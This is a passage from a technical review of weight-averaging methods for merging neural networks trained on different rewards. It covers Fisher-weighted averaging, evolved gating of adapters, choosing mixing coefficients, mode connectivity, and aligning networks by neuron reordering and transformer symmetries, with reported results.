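The last row of the table of losses uses the same endpoints but a separate λ for each coordinate. In the example, R_2 is four times as sensitive to y as R_1 is, while both are equally sensitive to x. For equal preferences, x should therefore come half from each endpoint, and y should come 80% from the second. This gives (2, −0.6), the exact optimum, and the same rule is exact for every μ. Lemma 3 implies this remedy when curvature differs between weights.

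Fisher-weighted averaging applies the idea to real networks. Nobody can measure the full curvature of a network with billions of weights, so the method estimates a single sensitivity F_i^j for each weight j of each model i. The estimate is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. The merged value of the weight is then

θ^j = Σ μ_i F_i^j θ_i^j / Σ μ_i F_i^j.

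For each model, this takes one gradient pass through some sample data and one stored number per weight. The merged network is no larger or slower than a plain average. The main weakness is that F measures how much a weight affects the model's probabilities, not the reward. If a weight strongly changes the wording of an answer but not its score, the method protects it unnecessarily. The estimate also treats the weights as independent, so it can't reproduce the optimum when the reward depends on combinations of them.

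### Evolving a mixture of experts

A compromise between one coefficient and billions is to use one set of coefficients per layer. Kong and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Soups, also lets these coefficients vary with the text. It works in four steps:

1. Train one low-rank adapter for each reward, exactly as for a rewarded soup, and freeze them all.
2. Add a small gating network. At every layer, it reads the model's internal features and outputs the coefficients for mixing the adapters' contributions at that layer.
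3. Start with a population of 20 or 40 gating networks with random weights. In each generation, combine and mutate them, score them all on fresh prompts, discard the dominated ones, and keep those that add most to the hypervolume.
4. Store the scores of the final population. For each new user, pick the gating network with the highest utility under that user's μ.

Varying the coefficients by prompt can help because a fixed λ applies the same mix of adapters to every question. With an equal preference for helpfulness and safety, the best mix may be mostly the helpful adapter when someone asks about holidays and mostly the safe one when someone asks how to break into a house.

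Evolutionary Soups had a higher mean utility than weight averaging with λ = μ on all three tasks, rising from 0.750 to 0.776 on safety-critical questions, from 0.665 to 0.730 on summaries and from 0.701 to 0.732 on the assistant task. Kong and colleagues also measured the largest weighted distance of any reward from its best value, which penalises a model for neglecting one objective. That distance fell by 29%, 21% and 12% respectively.

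The comparison favours the new method, because it picks the best of a whole population for each user while the soup is fixed at λ = μ. A soup with a well-chosen λ would be a fairer baseline. An ablation (a test with one component removed) also raises doubts about how much it helps to set separate coefficients for each layer. When Kong and colleagues used the same coefficients at every layer but still varied them with the prompt, utility on safety-critical questions fell from 0.776 to 0.750 with LLaMA-2-7B. With Qwen2-7B it fell only from 0.806 to 0.804, although the hypervolume fell by more.

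The search takes a lot of compute because scoring a gating network means generating text with it. Training the adapters for all three tasks took 152 GPU-hours, and evolving the gating networks took another 350. Scalarised training took 944 GPU-hours for the 53 preference settings in the study, so Evolutionary Soups uses less compute if many users have different preferences. With only a few known preferences, training a separate model for each could use less. Like multi-objective decoding, the method runs all the adapters on every token, so it needs more compute to generate text than a single averaged network.

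### Choosing the coefficients in practice

Choosing a better λ is often the easiest way to improve an ordinary soup. Setting λ to the preference weights is exact when mixing log-probabilities if all the specialists trained with the same KL penalty, but there is no such rule for averaging model weights. The right λ then depends on the curvature and units of the rewards, as in Lemma 2, and on how far each specialist has moved from the starting model.

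In Shi and colleagues' assistant, an equal average of the weights has a utility of 0.39 for a user who values all three raw scores equally. Coefficients of 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.6 for humour raise it to 0.51, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 raise it to 0.61. The humour specialist alone reaches 0.66. These differences are several times larger than the 0.05-point gap between weight averaging and multi-objective decoding.

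A user may object that the humour specialist isn't helpful at all. The problem is then the utility, because raw scores from three different reward models don't have comparable units. Rescaling the rewards, or setting a minimum for each, would express the preference better than any adjustment to λ.

Kong and colleagues' estimates of the utility lost by setting λ = μ are upper limits, because their oracle chose λ separately for each prompt after seeing the scores, which no fixed λ can do. The 24.7% improvement for summaries was also the largest across 21 preference settings, and the smallest was 4.4%. In the largest case, utility rose from 0.600 to 0.749, so setting λ = μ lost about 20% of the oracle's utility. Even users who cared about only one reward gained between 4% and 19% on summaries, which must come from choosing λ separately for each prompt.

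A realistic search uses validation prompts that played no part in training:

1. Write down the user's utility, including any rescaling or minimum scores. If the user can't state one, collect some examples that they have rated.
2. Evaluate a grid of averages. Include the specialists themselves and any scalarised model that is available.
3. Use the same prompts for every model, and store each model's score on every reward.
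4. Pick the model with the highest utility, then try a finer grid around it.
5. Measure the chosen model again on new prompts.

A developer who stores the separate scores needs to evaluate the grid only once, and can then recalculate the utilities for each new user with almost no computation. Evolutionary Soups selects a gating network this way, and the method works equally well for plain averages. The stored scores also help with uneven spacing, because the developer can add grid points where the scores change quickly.

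The last step guards against choosing a model that scored well by luck. If 11 models are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will exceed the true score by about 0.03 on average. Using the same prompts for every model reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

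## Why networks trained from scratch are usually not connected

Choosing λ carefully helps only if some of the averages work, and for networks trained from random weights they usually don't. Frankle and colleagues provided the original evidence, using the barrier measure described in the first section. They gave an image classifier random weights, made two copies, and trained both on the same images, varying only the random order and alteration of the images. They then interpolated between the two trained networks.

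Error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, LeNet, which recognises handwritten digits. ResNet-20's error on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes, rose from about 8% to about 90%, while LeNet's error rose by less than one percentage point. Size alone can't explain the difference, because LeNet has 266,000 weights and ResNet-20 has 274,000.

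Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before copying it, and trained the two copies to completion with the training data in different random orders. The table shows how much shared training each network needed before the barrier in test error fell below 2%.

| Network | Images | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | None | 0% |
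| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but gave every copy a full-length run after the split and restarted the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so for these two networks the cause was the state of the network at the split, not the length of training after it. They did not run this control for the two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which needed much more shared training. When connectivity was measured on training error instead of test error, ResNet-50 became connected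 only at a later split, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any split they tried.

Networks therefore need to share early training as well as a random start. This is consistent with the failure of the two simulated robot policies in *LEMUR*, which started from identical weights but shared no training. Endpoint models share all of pre-training, which is much longer than the shared phase of any split in the table. The comparison is limited, though, because Frankle's copies were always trained on the same objective, whereas models in a rewarded soup are trained on different rewards from the moment they separate.

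### Pre-trained and random starts compared

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet on photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest x-rays. They also trained the same architecture on each of these collections from random weights. For each kind of start, they did two runs and interpolated between the weights of the two trained networks.

There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some points on the line between them were slightly more accurate than either network. Two networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights. For photographs, the fine-tuned pair lay in a region where the average error was 21.1% and the typical deviation from that average was 0.4 percentage points. The researchers could not fit a pair trained from scratch into any such region without allowing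 unreasonably large deviations.

They also measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each pair:

| Images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest x-rays | 200 | 255 |

On the first three collections, the networks trained from scratch were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones. If the curvature is the same, the squared-distance bound then allows a dip 13 to 21 times as large. On chest x-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, which allows a dip 1.6 times as large. They still had a barrier between them, so distance is only part of the explanation.

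The x-ray networks differed much more in their features. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. At five depths in the network, the two fine-tuned networks scored between 0.16 and 0.82, while the two trained from scratch never scored above 0.05. The fine-tuned networks had kept and adapted the same inherited features, whereas each network trained from scratch had learned its own.

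### Different weights, same function

Two networks can average badly even if they behave identically, because many different lists of weights compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = b_1 · max(0, a_1 x) + b_2 · max(0, a_2 x).

Each neuron has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. Swapping the neurons, along with both their weights, only changes the order of the two terms in the sum. Averaging the original network with the swapped one is another matter:

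| Network | Neuron 1 (a, b) | Neuron 2 (a, b) | f(2) | f(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Swapped | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| Equal average | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons in the averaged network are averages of the same two original neurons, so they are identical. Whatever the original weights are, the two neurons together can therefore compute only what one neuron could. In this example, the incoming weights also cancel, so the output is zero for every input.

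Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, writes the general rule for deeper networks. Let W_i be the weight matrix of layer i, and σ_i a matrix that reorders the neurons in that layer. Replacing each W_i with

σ_i W_i σ_{i−1}⁻¹

leaves the network's function unchanged. The factor on the left reorders the layer's own neurons, and the factor on the right allows for the new order of the neurons that feed into it. The inputs and outputs of the whole network keep their order. A single hidden layer of 512 neurons has about 10^1166 possible orders.

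Nothing in training favours one order of neurons over another, so two networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with their neurons in the same order. Copies of the same random network start with matching orders, but a plausible reading of Frankle's results is that their neurons have not yet settled into roles, and that small differences in the data can lead the same neuron to take on different roles in the two copies. After pre-training, the roles are settled, and later training mostly refines them.

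Language models have further symmetries in their attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For each token, one weight matrix produces a query vector and another produces a key vector. The attention score between two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key. Shi and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of every weight in both matrices changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. But if Q and K are the two matrices, the average of the original and reversed models has the matrices

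(1 − 2λ) Q and (1 − 2λ) K,

and its attention scores are (1 − 2λ)² times the original ones. At λ = 0.25 they have shrunk to a quarter. At the midpoint they are all zero, so the layer gives every token equal attention and the information about which tokens matter is gone.

Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that averaging can fail even when the specialists differ only in their last layer. The counterexample is valid, but fine-tuning is unlikely to produce it. To flip the sign of a matrix, training would have to change it by twice its norm, passing through or around zero, with no gain in performance at the end. But nothing makes the signs match between two random initializations.

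Reversing signs is one case of a much larger symmetry. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists the transformations that leave a transformer's function unchanged. In a standard attention head, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and the key matrix by the inverse of M's transpose leaves the scores the same. Reversing the signs corresponds to M = −I, where I is the identity matrix. The value and output matrices have a similar freedom, and one can also rotate the coordinates that carry information between layers, provided the rotation is the same for every layer. Every transformer of this kind therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, while reordering alone gives a very large but finite number.

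### Aligning networks before averaging

If mismatched orders cause the barrier, matching them first should remove it. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that networks trained from different random starts are linearly connected after a suitable reordering. Even if such a reordering exists, someone who wants to average two networks still has to find it among an astronomical number of candidates.

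Git Re-Basin, a family of methods that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published in 2022, made the search practical. Chijiwa describes the version that uses only the weights. It looks for the reordering π of the first network that minimises the squared distance to the second, ‖πθ_1 − θ_2‖², one layer at a time:

1. Hold the order of every layer fixed except one.
2. Score every possible pair of neurons in that layer, one from each network, by how well their incoming and outgoing weights agree.
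3. Match the neurons one to one so that the total score is as high as possible.
4. Move to another layer, and continue until no order changes.

The third step is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and fast algorithms can solve it. In the example with two neurons, the score of a pair is the product of their incoming weights plus the product of their outgoing weights. Keeping the order gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4, while swapping the neurons gives 10 + 2 = 12. The method therefore swaps them back, which makes the two networks identical before averaging.

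Real networks are not exact reorderings of each other, and the early successes were limited. *Mode Combinability* (2023), which studies averages of aligned models, reports that the original results held only for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, and 16 or 32 times the usual number of neurons per layer. Jordan and colleagues later extended the results to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals differently, and to networks without normalisation.

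Width helps because a neuron in a very wide layer is more likely to have a close match in the other network. Chijiwa proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of the neurons makes the expected gradients of two random networks almost the same, so they start to learn in nearly the same way. In modern architectures, he finds that this similarity weakens or breaks down after a few hundred training steps.

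Normalisation needs special treatment because the average of two unrelated weights with the same variance has half that variance. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, note that this loss of variance hinders further training, and they rescale each layer after every averaging step to restore it.

Most of the early evidence concerned single pairs of networks, with a separate reordering for each pair. Sharma and colleagues found that a single reordering that aligns two finished networks also aligns the partly trained versions from the same stages of the two runs. They also found that it works for every network in the same linearly connected basin as the first network. Their experiments did not involve rewards, but if the result holds for reward training, a developer could align two independently pre-trained models once and reuse the reordering for every specialist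 fine-tuned from them.

Reordering neurons can't remove every difference between two networks. The similarity score that Neyshabur and colleagues used doesn't depend on neuron order, so a low score can't come from a mismatch in order. By that measure, their x-ray networks had learned different features, which reordering could not make the same.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one block of a network with several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to a given input. This adds a symmetry, because reordering the experts along with their entries in the gate leaves the output unchanged. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some technical conditions, the only symmetries of the gating mechanism are reordering the experts and adding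 the same shift to all the gate's scores. Of these two, only the reordering can affect the barrier.

The alignment method first matches the experts of one model with those of the other, by comparing either the gate's weights or the experts' own weights. It then matches the neurons inside each pair of experts. Four experts have 24 possible orders, few enough to test them all, and the order the method chose usually ranked between second and fifth best. A poor order gave a barrier almost as high as with no alignment.

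Tran and colleagues tested transformers of two to six layers on CIFAR-10 and reported the ratio of the loss barrier after alignment to the barrier before it. The ratios range from 4.2 to 10.8. The table gives no unit, but the ratios must be percentages if alignment lowered the barrier. In that case, alignment removed 89% to 96% of it. Larger experiments on images and text also produced paths with consistently low loss.

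These models are only partly independent. The researchers put a randomly initialised mixture-of-experts block into a pre-trained transformer and trained only that block, using a different random seed for each model. The rest of the network was identical in both models, which makes them considerably easier to align than two models trained separately from scratch.

### Transformers with billions of weights

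Li and Shen attempted the harder problem with pairs of published models. They started from an extended version of Git Re-Basin's matching that also covers rotations and the symmetries inside attention heads, then adjusted the continuous transformations by gradient descent. At each step, they picked a random λ, averaged the two transformed models in that proportion, and changed the transformations to lower the loss of the averaged model. The transformations do not affect the endpoint models' behaviour.

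This method transforms both models, whereas earlier methods kept one fixed and transformed the other to bring it closer. Li and Shen prove that any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one model, so transforming both adds no freedom. It still produced lower barriers, probably because it makes the search easier.

The table gives the loss barriers, measured from the mean of the two endpoint losses. The vision model classifies ImageNet pictures, and the others predict text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

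| Model | No alignment | Matching weights only | Learned alignment of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large (vision) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | not given | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

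Matching the weights barely reduced the barrier, and for the billion-weight Pythia models it slightly increased it. The method is designed to reduce the distance between the weights, which is evidently a poor guide to the loss in networks of this kind. Learned alignment removed more than 80% of the barrier in every case. For the vision models, accuracy near the midpoint had been about 0.1%, no better than guessing. After alignment it never fell below 69%, compared with 83% and 86% for the endpoint models.

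Using the attention symmetries lowered the barrier substantially. For a smaller vision model, the barrier after alignment was 0.82, compared with 1.48 without the transformations inside the attention heads. Reordering neurons alone would therefore not have been enough, which supports the point of Shi and colleagues' example.

The reported barrier makes the language results look better than they are. The two Pythia models, each with a billion weights, have a perplexity of about 17.7 on WikiText, where lower is better. After alignment, their weighted average has a perplexity of 22.3 at the midpoint but 13.0 at λ = 0.1, well below both endpoints. The alignment procedure trained on other text from WikiText, so the mixtures have probably adapted to that collection. The endpoint models have not, because the transformations can't change their behaviour. The loss rises by 0.54 from λ = 0.1 to the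 midpoint, more than twice the reported barrier.

Tests on other tasks confirm that much is missing. The table shows the accuracy of the billion-weight Pythia models on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | Original model | Merged without alignment | Merged after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 71.0% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Science (SciQ) | 83.9% | 35.5% | 64.4% |
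| School science (ARC-Easy) | 56.7% | 29.1% | 37.2% |

Alignment recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy on SciQ, 29% on ARC-Easy and 12% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't by itself imply that other abilities are intact, and suggest that a larger training budget for the alignment might help. This is a serious weakness when a condition has to hold on every reward separately, because a method that aligns two models on one loss may leave large drops in performance on other measures.

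It is also unclear how independent the Pythia models were, because Li and Shen describe them as independently trained but don't state whether the models in each pair began with the same random weights. One model in each pair trained on a large text collection and the other on a version without duplicates. Either way, the high barriers before alignment show that they were not connected. The OLMo pair kept by far the highest barrier, and Li and Shen can't tell whether the data, the starting weights or the course of training was responsible.

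### The optimiser and curved paths

Alignment assumes that two training runs find roughly the same solution in different coordinates. That is less likely if the runs use different optimisers, the rules that use the slope of the loss to update the weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. Both include weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. If training with AdamW converges, this pull limits the size of each weight. With Muon, it limits how far a weight matrix can stretch any input. The two optimisers therefore reach different solutions among those that fit the data.

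For networks with a single hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the solutions satisfying one optimiser's limit form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. They also construct an example with two hidden neurons in which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate regions. Every path from one region to the other, straight or curved, passes through a point where the loss is at least ½, although the loss is zero at both ends.

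These theorems concern connection by continuous paths of any shape, which is a weaker property than linear mode connectivity. The researchers tested both properties on small GPT-2 language models, with about 30 million weights, which they trained on five text collections and aligned with a learned method. On a straight line, the barrier was still 0.26 to 0.45 between two models trained with AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 between two trained with Muon, depending on the collection. When they allowed the path one bend and trained the network at the bend, the barriers fell to 0.06 or less. A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model with little rise in loss. The straight-line figures are all for pairs trained with the same optimiser, so they don't show how much using different optimisers would add to the barrier.

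In 2018, two groups found curved paths between independently trained image classifiers along which the loss barely rises. Yao and colleagues recently found such paths between diffusion models that generate pictures of flowers, and between models that match pictures with captions. Independently trained networks are therefore not isolated from each other in weight space, but the loss usually rises along the straight line between them.

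A curved path is much less useful than a straight one for trading off rewards, because finding it requires training, while averaging weights along a straight line requires only arithmetic. Yao and colleagues' method repeatedly moves part of the network a short way towards the other endpoint, rescales the weights, and trains the result until its loss is low again. A developer willing to train the points in between could train them on weighted sums of the rewards instead.

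Using the same optimiser for every endpoint model is a sensible precaution in a rewarded soup. Rame and colleagues changed only the reward between runs, so their optimiser was the same throughout.

### Different rewards from random weights

Rame and colleagues state that linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch, so they pre-trained the humanoid's running policy before fine-tuning it on the two rewards. The success of the humanoid soup is therefore not evidence about policies trained from random weights. In 2023 they judged that methods for reordering neurons had so far had "moderate empirical results", but called combining these methods with rewarded soups a promising research direction.

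There seems to be little or no published work on aligning networks trained from scratch on different rewards. The alignment studies described above all measure a loss or an accuracy, usually the one both networks were trained on.

Such a test would be easy to evaluate, because a transformation that preserves a network's function also preserves its score on every reward. Aligning the endpoint models therefore leaves the chord unchanged and can change only the averaged network's score. If the averaged network scores below the chord before alignment and on or above it afterwards, the alignment must have caused the improvement.

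Finding the alignment would be harder than in the existing studies, because networks that learn different behaviour from the first step may have features with no counterpart in the other network. For example, a robot that learns to run as fast as possible and one that learns to move with little effort might develop quite different gaits. Matching by weights alone already fails for large transformers that share a task. Learned alignment could use the rewards themselves, by adjusting the transformations to raise the averaged network's scores. But scoring the averaged network requires generating outputs from it at every step, so the procedure would begin to resemble the scalarised training that a soup is supposed to avoid.

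Training can also enforce the connection from the start instead of restoring it afterwards, as Gaya and colleagues did in 2022 for reinforcement learning from scratch. With two networks, each training step picks a random λ, runs the averaged network θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_1 + λθ_2, and computes the gradient g of its reward with respect to its weights. By the chain rule, the gradient is (1 − λ)g with respect to θ_1 and λg with respect to θ_2, so one evaluation of the averaged network provides the gradients for both endpoints. Because λ is random, this trains points all along the line, and a dip between the endpoints lowers the reward being maximized.

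With several rewards, each average would also need an objective. A natural choice is the weighted sum of the rewards with μ = λ, which would make every point on the line a scalarised model built from the same two sets of weights. The endpoint models could then no longer be trained separately, so adding a third reward would mean retraining the first two, whereas a rewarded soup with a shared pre-trained start needs only one more run.
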